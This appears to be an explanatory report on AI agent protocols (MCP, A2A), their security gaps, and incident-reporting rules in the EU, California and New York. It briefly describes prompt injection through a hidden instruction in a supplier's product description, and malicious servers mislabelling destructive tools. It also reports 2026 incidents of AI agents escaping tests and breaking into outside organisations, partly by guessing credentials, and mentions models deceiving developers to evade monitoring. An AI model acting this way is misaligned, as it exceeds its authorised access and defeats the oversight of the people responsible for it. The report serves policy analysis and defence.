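An AI agent that orders stock or books travel has to exchange messages with software that other companies wrote. Two protocols, or sets of rules for messages between programs, are widely supported. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases and calendars, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025. By August 2026, one consortium ran both protocols, and its backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

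Both are compatibility standards, and rivals agreed on them much faster than phone companies or carmakers agreed on radios. Rivals have been slower to agree on how to identify agents, limit what they may do and record what they did.

### One order, two protocols

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The ingredient might be tomatoes.

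The agent first checks the stock. The restaurant's inventory system has an MCP server, a program that lets AI applications use the system. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The AI model that runs the agent picks the tool for checking stock and sends "tomatoes" as the input. The server looks up the figure and returns "4 kilograms".

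The restaurant's agent then looks for a supplier. A supplier's agent can publish an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills, the versions of A2A it supports and its security requirements. The restaurant's agent reads the card and asks for 20 kilograms by Friday. Finding that much may take a while, so the supplier's agent opens a task with its own identifier. It can report progress, or pause the task to ask whether another variety would do. The restaurant's agent sees these messages and the final quote, but not how the supplier's agent arrived at it.

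| | MCP: agent to inventory system | A2A: agent to supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | The server lists its tools | The Agent Card lists skills and requirements |
| **Message** | A call to one tool, with inputs | A message, or a task that may run for hours |
| **Permission** | A token, if the server asks for one | Whatever method the Agent Card names |
| **Result** | The tool's output | Progress reports, questions and finished work |

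Once a user approves an agent's access, an authorisation server issues a token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to later requests. The 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires these servers to follow OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets one application use an account in another without receiving the password.

Two more protocols cover the purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) sets the checkout format, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies proof that someone authorised the payment.

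All these rules concern the form of a message. If the restaurant's agent orders 200 kilograms by mistake, the order is still valid.

### From company projects to a consortium

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google did so the following month. By November, engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic were working together on an extension that lets MCP tools display interactive screens, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF.

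Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation too. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, the first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026, and A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026.

Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled in 2026 to more than 400 million by July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Support for A2A grew from more than 50 organisations to more than 150 in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The AAIF started with fewer than 40 members. It counted 146 in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and had more than 250 when Axios published *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

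These figures come from the protocols' backers and are weak evidence of how much people use the protocols. One company's automated systems can download the same kit thousands of times, and an organisation can support a protocol without running it. Named deployments are better evidence. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms.

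### Why rivals agreed

A shared protocol saves developers work. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers. If ten AI applications each needed a custom connection to 950 services, developers would have to write 9,500 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 960 implementations.

A company that adopted early could also connect its own database to one AI application and benefit the same day, whereas the first buyer of a vehicle radio had to wait for others to install one.

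Companies had little reason to fight over whose design won, because nobody collects royalties on either protocol. A2A uses the Apache licence, which requires contributors to give users a free licence to any of their patents that their contributions need. Motorola had royalties to lose when it refused similar terms for GSM. AI companies instead earn their money from models and cloud services, which become more useful as they connect to more things. But the Apache terms don't bind companies that contributed nothing, so one with a relevant patent could still demand payment.

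This is close to the case that Besen and Saloner call coordination. A company that built its products on A2A might still have worried that Google, as its owner, would change the protocol to suit itself. Handing the protocols to a foundation made such changes harder.

Software gateways reduced the risk of choosing the wrong protocol. Jones and Blount note that a simple A2A skill can appear to an agent as an MCP tool. A developer who picked the less popular protocol can often write a translator, whereas a car with the wrong radio needs new hardware. The AAIF also hosts agentgateway, a program that sits between agents and the systems they use, directs their traffic and applies the owner's policies to it.

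MCP and A2A were never really competing, so the speed of the agreement is less remarkable than it looks. IBM's protocol did compete with A2A, but it was only months old and had few users to protect when the two merged. The lack of direct competition may extend beyond these protocols. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, looked at the work of two of the main internet standards bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect.

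MCP and A2A may overlap more in future. MCP's developers have added long-running tasks, and the August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap includes ways for a server to contact an agent when something happens. Both features are useful for tools, but they bring MCP closer to what A2A does. The shared foundation gives the two groups somewhere to settle such overlaps, although it can't force either to give up a feature.

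### Where companies still compete

Companies have found it harder to agree on a protocol for purchases. Google developed AP2, which more than 60 organisations in payments and finance supported by April 2026. UCP, which Google developed with the shopping platform Shopify, works with AP2. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had already released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and it does much of what UCP does.

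Companies have more at stake in which of these checkout protocols wins than they did with MCP, because the checkout affects who deals with the customer, who sees the data and who can charge a fee. But a split would probably do less damage here than it did in vehicle radio. A large shop can pay for the extra programming to support both protocols. Small shops will mostly depend on whichever ones their software supplier offers.

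Discovery is also unsettled. A2A defines the Agent Card but leaves each organisation to decide where agents should look for cards. In August 2026, MCP's developers were still working on a similar card that would describe a server before an agent connects to it.

### Tests without a trademark

Two programs can follow the same specification and still fail to work together, as early Wi-Fi products did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is written in English, and programmers have to translate it into code. According to an MCP proposal on testing, tests sometimes reveal differences between two supposedly compliant software kits.

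The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released a set of conformance tests on 23 January 2026 and published a ranking of its software development kits (SDKs) a month later, according to MCP's *SDK Tiering System*. To qualify for Tier 1, an SDK must pass every test and meet other requirements. Tier 2 requires a pass rate of 80 percent, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The proposal behind the ranking would let developers display an SDK's score as a badge.

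In an August 2026 audit, the official kit for the programming language PHP passed all 67 tests for servers but only 10 of 50 for clients, the programs that connect to servers. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* attributes almost all the failures to authorisation, where the kit failed 38 of 39 scenarios. A client that cannot complete a login normally gets no access, so the immediate result is inconvenience rather than a break-in, but the failure tempts developers to use a permanent key instead. The PHP developers list the gaps openly. Other kits do better, and the Ruby kit reached Tier 1 with a perfect score.

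The tests cover the kits, and a company can still build a faulty product with a Tier 1 kit, so none of this is equivalent to a certification mark like the Wi-Fi logo. A2A was further behind in April 2026, when the Linux Foundation still listed an interoperability specification and expanded testing as future work.

### Access rules for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as "a way to wire up local tools", according to its March 2026 roadmap. A login adds little when an application connects to a program on the same computer, but it matters much more when the server is on the internet and belongs to another company. A draft MCP specification from May 2026 still made authorisation optional for everyone.

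The July 2026 version tightened the rules for those who do use it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes, all familiar from ordinary web logins. Some are needed because one agent may use many servers. Suppose the restaurant's agent holds credentials for its accounting system and then connects to a dishonest supplier. The supplier could try to make the agent confuse the two authorisation servers and send the accounting credentials to the wrong one. An agent must now check which authorisation server issued a response, if the response includes that information, and may use its credentials only with the server that issued them.

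The August roadmap acknowledges a larger gap in MCP's authorisation, which is designed for a person to approve access in a browser. Many agents now run in the cloud while their user is away, or pass part of a job to another agent. The developers want servers to recognise such agents without relying on "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". API keys are passwords for software and often stay valid for months.

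Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. One planned remedy, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties each token to a secret key that the agent never sends, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

People often bypass these protections. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency NIST, says companies are putting features before security in their early agents. Users give agents their own passwords, and developers leave permanent keys in unprotected files. Companies also give agents much broader access than a task requires. Asking a person to approve every step is unreliable, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

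### Weaknesses that remain

Some attacks exploit a program that holds permissions on behalf of several users. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* describes one in which an attacker tricks such a program into fetching a user's token and sending it to the attacker. The playbook recommends recording which user has approved which client, and checking this record before starting a login. Newer rules can also tie a token to one server, which limits where a thief can use it, but they don't replace the approval check.

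Another weakness comes from a useful feature that lets an MCP server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. A malicious server could use it to ask for a password. According to NIST's article, MCP's guidance is against requesting sensitive information this way. However, a dishonest developer can ignore that guidance.

Authorisation also cannot stop someone from misleading an agent that already has access. For example, a supplier's product description could contain a hidden instruction to forward the restaurant's customer list. This attack, called prompt injection, sometimes works because AI models process such text alongside their user's instructions. The agent's resulting request would still carry a valid token and follow the protocol. Narrow permissions limit the harm, because an agent without access to the customer list cannot forward it.

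MCP lets a server label its tools as, for example, read-only or destructive, so that applications can handle risky tools more cautiously. But each server supplies its own labels, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as harmless.

### Identity and records across companies

Suppose the restaurant receives 200 kilograms of tomatoes. Its records show an order for 20, but the supplier's show 200. The supplier's agent had passed the request to a third company's agent. To find the mistake, an investigator needs all three companies' records to identify each agent and refer to the same order.

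Shared passwords make it hard to tell an agent's actions from its user's, because the records show the user's name for both. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a consortium that develops login standards, told NIST in March that agents require more detailed responses from identity systems than those systems can yet provide reliably.

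MCP does little to create a common record. The July 2026 release began to phase out its built-in logging, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. Investigators lose little by this, because the feature mainly helped developers find faults. However, when a user clicks something on a tool's interactive screen, the request goes through the same consent and audit steps as any other tool call.

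Work on a shared method for tracing agents has barely started. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco included a session on delegation and traceability. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF usually holds to see whether there is enough interest to form a working group. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents would reveal about the people who use them, a serious question for any scheme that links every action to a person.

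Companies have less incentive to agree on records than on messages. A restaurant whose agent can't contact a supplier loses an order immediately. Missing records don't hurt it until there is a dispute, and complete records might show that the restaurant made the mistake. These incentives are closer to those in the two-firm testing game without a penalty.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

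NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that companies might adopt agents slowly if the agents were unreliable or could not work together. CAISI planned to support industry standards and open-source protocols, and pay for research on agent security and identity. It also wanted to strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary.

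The Initiative cannot have caused the agreement on MCP and A2A, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Block had founded the AAIF two months earlier. The Initiative had more left to do on security. In February, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked companies how they identify agents and what support they were seeing for MCP. NIST used the answers in its August article on bad habits. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

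In October CAISI, by then renamed, also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving agents, together with two security agencies (listed as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. A common vocabulary for attacks lets companies compare what they have tested.

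After nearly ten months, this work consists mainly of questions, advice and drafts. That is not especially slow for a standards agency, and NIST was also still working on older technology. In May, Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate earlier AI systems (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*). But voluntary advice does not change the incentives for a company that prefers to save the money.

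### Adding security to a protocol that companies need

MCP's maintainers could make security compulsory, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did with encryption, because so many companies now depend on the protocol. The July 2026 changes suggest that this can work. Developers tightened the login rules after MCP had become popular, and Anthropic advertised the change as an improvement because it let MCP servers connect to the login systems that large companies use.

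Businesses wanted those changes, though. A company that opens its files to agents will suffer if a stranger gets in, so it has a reason to pay for good authorisation. Similarly, a shop or bank that may have to cover a disputed purchase wants proof that the customer approved it, which AP2 provides.

MCP also lacks a penalty as strong as losing the Wi-Fi logo. A server's owner can leave out authorisation, and a kit that fails nearly all the authorisation tests can still be an official Tier 3 kit. The companies that run popular AI applications could create a stronger penalty by refusing to list or connect to servers that break certain rules. Anthropic already decides which servers appear in Claude's directory. But if each company wrote its own rules, server owners might face conflicting requirements, and a company could favour its own products. A common set of rules from the AAIF would avoid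 much of this, if its members could agree on one.

Rules that mainly protect outsiders would be harder to add, because few customers will pay extra for an agent that keeps records for someone else's benefit or refuses to send thousands of unwanted requests to small suppliers. An access rule also can't show whether a model will use its access sensibly, so the model's behaviour has to be tested.

### The risk of a shared flaw

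A protocol that everyone uses can also give everyone the same weakness, as WEP did in early Wi-Fi. Suppose 100 companies each write their own connection software, and each version has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. On average, ten companies have a flaw, but there is practically no chance that all 100 do. If they all use one well-tested kit with a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, the average falls to two, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 are vulnerable at once.

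In this example the shared kit is the better choice unless a simultaneous failure costs each company more than five times as much as a separate one. It might, if the same attack shut down every supplier a hospital could turn to. For most businesses the shared kit is probably still better, particularly since the realistic alternative is often a hurried custom connection with a permanent key. MCP also has separate kits for Python, Go, Ruby and other languages, so a programming error in one need not affect the rest, although a mistake in the specification could affect them all.

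A stronger version of the objection is that even a perfectly secure protocol would make accidents more common if companies connected agents carelessly. MCP makes connections easy, which encourages companies to give agents access to more systems. NIST warns in its article that an agent with broad access may use tools in ways its owner did not expect and delete entire datasets.

Developers can fix a shared kit once, but each server's owner still has to install the new version. The July 2026 release made this more work for some owners because it removed sessions, which had let a server remember earlier requests. Each request must now include all the information the server needs. PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising technology companies would have to rebuild their servers. Owners who delay that work also go without the release's tighter login rules.

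## Reporting AI incidents

A company that finds a flaw in a shared protocol can fix its own software and tell nobody. Other companies may then discover the flaw only when it harms them too. An incident report can warn them, but the company that files it may face lawsuits and lose customers.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). All three developers made some information public, but companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off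 Script*).

### The form and the duty to file it

A reporting standard can set the format of a report, which is the questions to answer and the terms to use. It can also set which events a company must report, how soon and to whom. The format is a measurement standard because it lets people count and compare incidents at different companies, while the duty to report is much closer to a safety standard.

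Companies have little reason to resist a shared format for incident reports. It commits them to nothing and saves them from describing the same event in several ways. This resembles Besen and Saloner's public-good case, in which governments tend to write the standard. Disagreement over the format also does limited damage, because software can usually convert reports from one format to another.

A company can gain by staying silent about its failures, even when every company would be better off if all of them reported. Suppose five companies run similar agents, and each discovers one serious failure a year. Filing a report harms a company by 2, through legal bills, bad publicity and evidence for anyone who wants to sue. The report is worth 1 to each of the other four companies, because they can prevent the same failure. If all five report, each gains 4 from the others' reports and loses 2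 from its own, leaving it 2 better off than if nobody had reported. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains 4 and loses nothing. The incentives are the same as in the testing game, except that there are five players and no penalty.

Real companies sometimes have reasons to report incidents. The organisations that the agents broke into in 2026 could have gone public themselves, so silence would have been risky for the developers. A developer faces no such pressure when only it can see the incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that, for most types of AI incident, almost no one but developers can see the early signs, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them. They did not measure how often developers conceal anything.

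### The OECD questions and the ETSI record

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a common format in 2025 that European bodies have since built on. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including an AI incident database and a portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that covered something important the ten left out.

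Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that made it are optional. Leaving these optional makes sense for a member of the public, who may not know which model a chatbot uses, but it is very lenient for a developer. The OECD does expect some reporting schemes to make more criteria compulsory.

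The OECD defines an incident broadly, as any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, and people can report hazards on the same form. Under the framework, each country decides who has to report and what happens after a report.

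ETSI, the standards body that took over GSM, published its AI Common Incident Expression in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the OECD's questions into a record that computers can exchange. It adds a version number, for a total of 30 fields, eight of them compulsory.

The copy contains errors. The OECD's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", but ETSI's leaves out "disaster" and lists "incident" twice. ETSI's list of AI tasks also omits content generation, so someone reporting a fake image would have to type in the task by hand. The template for software lacks several commas that its data format requires, so a program would reject it as printed. ETSI can easily fix these errors, but they suggest that few people had tried the format before ETSI published it.

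The other document works more like a gateway. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) reports that the existing incident databases have different structures and no common way to locate one another. ETSI designed a short directory entry that gives a database's type, name, address and contact details. Anyone can copy the directory and add to it, and each database keeps its own format. ETSI did not try to merge the databases because outside researchers, governments and companies fixing security holes want different information.

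Neither organisation can make a company fill in its form.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems. In the text that ETSI reprinted in March 2026, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can file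 an incomplete report and finish it later.

Lawyers and companies have struggled with the definition. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of terms that the act leaves vague or undefined. The act required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a template in late September and said it wanted to align its approach with the OECD's. The guidance also has to fit with older reporting laws. For example, banks already report major computer failures under separate rules, so they must file an additional AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman.

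In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason the regulation gives is that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The reporting duty in Article 73 was not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

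The reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template that makes this duty more precise. Digital Policy Alert links the template's questions to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed.

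According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due every four weeks. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which slightly reduces the legal risk of filing.

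Developers have had this duty since August 2025, although FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order changes to a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover. The Commission says it will normally try talking to the developer first.

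### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law covers much less than the OECD's definition. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to actual harm, such as an injury. The law also covers catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring counts even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to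 provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Both states' laws and the AI Act also require developers to assess models before anything goes wrong.

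| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Made public | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD** | Any AI incident or hazard | None | Whoever adopts the form | Recipient decides | Voluntary |
| **ETSI** | As OECD | None | Any database | Each database decides | Voluntary |
| **EU, high-risk systems** | Four kinds of serious harm | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some harms | National authority | No routine publication | High-risk rules postponed to 2027–28 |
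| **EU, most capable models** | Serious harm or serious security breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No routine publication | In force, with fines since August |
| **California** | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | In force |
| **New York** | Close to California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the new office | Starts January 2027 |

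### One leak under several laws

Suppose a European hotel chain uses an AI agent to answer guests' emails. The agent runs on a leading model from a Californian developer. On Monday 30 November 2026, it starts attaching a file with the names, addresses and travel dates of 10,000 guests to its replies. Staff notice on Tuesday morning and switch the agent off. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs and apologies cost the hotel chain €200,000.

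| | Must anyone report? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| **EU data protection law** | Yes, the hotel chain, if the leak puts guests at risk | 4 December |
| **EU, most capable models** | The developer, if this is a "serious" incident | 6 or 16 December |
| **EU, high-risk systems** | No, because answering hotel emails is not a high-risk use | None |
| **California** | No, because nobody was hurt and the damage is too small | None |
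| **New York** | No, the law is not yet in force | None |
| **OECD and ETSI** | No, but anyone may submit a report | None |

The shortest deadline comes from Europe's general data protection law, which is not specific to AI and gives the hotel chain 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The authority will learn whose records leaked, but it may not learn which model was involved or why it attached the file, which a developer would need to know to prevent another leak.

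The developer's duty to report depends on how it classifies the event. It has five days to report a serious security breach and 15 to report an infringement of the guests' fundamental right to data protection. It could also conclude that a leak stopped within a day was not serious enough to report. The dates in the table assume that the hotel chain tells the developer on Tuesday. If the chain waits three weeks, the developer's reporting period doesn't start until then.

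Small changes to the story can lead to very different reporting duties. An agent that leaked job applications would probably be a high-risk system, so from December 2027 its provider would have 15 days to report. If the hotel's agent had concealed the leak from the developer's monitoring, California's deception trigger might apply, but only if the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

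If the same fault leaks 10,000 records at each of 50 hotel chains, half a million people are affected, but each chain sees only one modest leak. Gomez and colleagues found no rule in either the AI Act or SB 53 for adding such incidents together. Europe's financial regulators, however, require financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause and compare the total with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses.

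A shared format would help investigators connect the 50 leaks by letting them search for the same model and the same failure, but only if the hotels or the developer had filed reports and filled in the optional field that names the model.

### What companies and databases have reported

The public evidence on company reports is a few individual cases, not totals. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report under the AI Act that the law may not have required. In the "RubyGems" case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have been unsure of the threshold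 in both cases, so they are weak evidence about its honesty.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the act mainly covers products on the market, though an unreleased model can still do damage if it reaches the internet. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

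The AI Office acted before lawyers had settled the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the office sent both companies formal questions about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This is the best evidence so far that voluntary accounts leave out things a regulator wants to know, although the AI Office has not published a list of what was missing.

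Among the public databases, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents in the news, while the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies on editors who review submissions. By April 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry numbers had passed 1,370. That figure is a poor measure of harm, because one entry can describe a single quarrel over a piece of software while another covers OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

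Nobody knows how many incidents the databases miss. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture fish. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Both databases depend heavily on the press, so they will tend to contain the same well-publicised cases and miss the same private ones. Their overlap would therefore make them look more complete than they are. Entries could also rise because journalists had become more interested in AI, even if AI had not become more dangerous.

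### When to alert other countries

Most AI incidents don't require a government to alert other countries. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for identifying those that do, drawn partly from rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and financial failures.

The first two check whether AI helped cause the event and whether existing law excludes it, as it may for military uses. The third sends an incident straight to international coordination if a model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone has stolen its weights, or if the developer has lost control of it. This applies even if no harm has occurred yet. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic.

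The remaining criteria are whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere. The incident then gets one of three labels: "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Alert" means that other countries should get the information but need not coordinate a response.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". One of the "escalate" incidents was a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. One of the alerts involved Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database within three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The hotel leak would probably be an alert too if other companies used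 the same faulty agent.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They worked less well for an image generator that users exploited to make sexualised pictures of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each picture alone fell below the threshold for severe harm, so the case reached "escalate" only after the team assessed the pictures together. Even then, the incident did not meet the scale's definition of severe in any single category of harm. The result depended on the team's judgement, and another team might have decided differently. The same team designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and ran the test, so the test is useful but not independent.

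Psychological harm from chatbots poses a deeper problem because it is continuous. If hundreds of thousands of people are at risk every week, a rule that reacts to widespread harm will be triggered all the time, and governments will stop paying attention. Gomez and colleagues suggest a method from banking, where companies accept that some fraud is always happening and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. For AI, this would require developers to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic looks for conversations that could undermine a person's ability to think and act independently. Converting their reports to a shared format would not allow anyone to add the two figures together or set a common limit for them, because the companies measure different things.

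### Compulsory reports and confidential ones

Lawmakers have more to decide than whether to make reporting compulsory. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND set out seven choices:

- what the system is for
- who sends reports and who receives them
- which types of incident it covers
- whether harm must already have happened
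- how anyone enforces it
- whether reporters can remain anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

They also studied nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries. The choices made in designing such a system affect each other. For example, a system meant to punish negligence needs names and evidence, while one meant to spread lessons can often do without names.

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that the developer and the police may each see only part of an incident. If a model helps a user plan an attack, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what the user did next, while the police investigating the attack may not know about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues argue that a voluntary system leaves it to the developer to disclose the conversation, though the developer has the least reason to do so. A legal duty to report also keeps honest companies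 from losing customers to rivals that hide their failures.

Mandatory reporting has drawbacks, however. Lawyers may cut reports down to the minimum the law requires. A deadline that starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident gives the company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. Regulators can partly prevent this by requiring companies to monitor their systems, but then they have to check the monitoring too.

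The best-known example of confidential voluntary reporting is in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally will not penalize the pilot for it. NASA has collected more than two million reports, many of them about near misses that accident investigators would not otherwise have heard of. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses.

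A pilot shares the danger of a flight, whereas an AI company may lose very little when its model harms a stranger. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with the most capable models, so removing a company's name from a report would often not hide its identity. A confidential channel might work better for the companies' employees, or for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, such as the hotel chain.

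Governments can also combine the two approaches. In the example with five companies, a public report cost the company that filed it 2. If a concealed incident had a 20 percent chance of coming to light, the fine for concealment would have to exceed 10 to make reporting cheaper, because 20 percent of 10 is 2. If confidentiality cut the cost of a report to 0.5, any fine above 2.5 would be enough. A regulator that keeps reports confidential can therefore get the same result with a much smaller fine or a lower chance of detecting concealment.

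California's system works roughly like this, with compulsory reports that the state keeps out of its public records. But in the example, the other four companies gained only because they learned about the failure in time to prevent it. If the regulator doesn't share the report, they gain nothing, and the company that reported is still worse off for reporting. An anonymous yearly summary may be useful to lawmakers, but a hotel chain that runs the same faulty agent needs a warning within days. The European duties don't guarantee one either, because they set a deadline for companies to tell the authorities but not for the authorities to tell anyone else who could be affected.

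## Evaluating AI models for safety

An evaluation tries to find a model's failures before they happen, by setting it tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it does. An agreed way to run an evaluation is a measurement standard, because it lets people compare models from different companies. It becomes a safety standard when someone also sets a limit, meaning a result that obliges the developer to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Governments and companies have made some progress on shared methods, but a common limit is much harder to agree on, and OpenAI and Anthropic began a public argument about one in late 2026.

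### The parts of an evaluation

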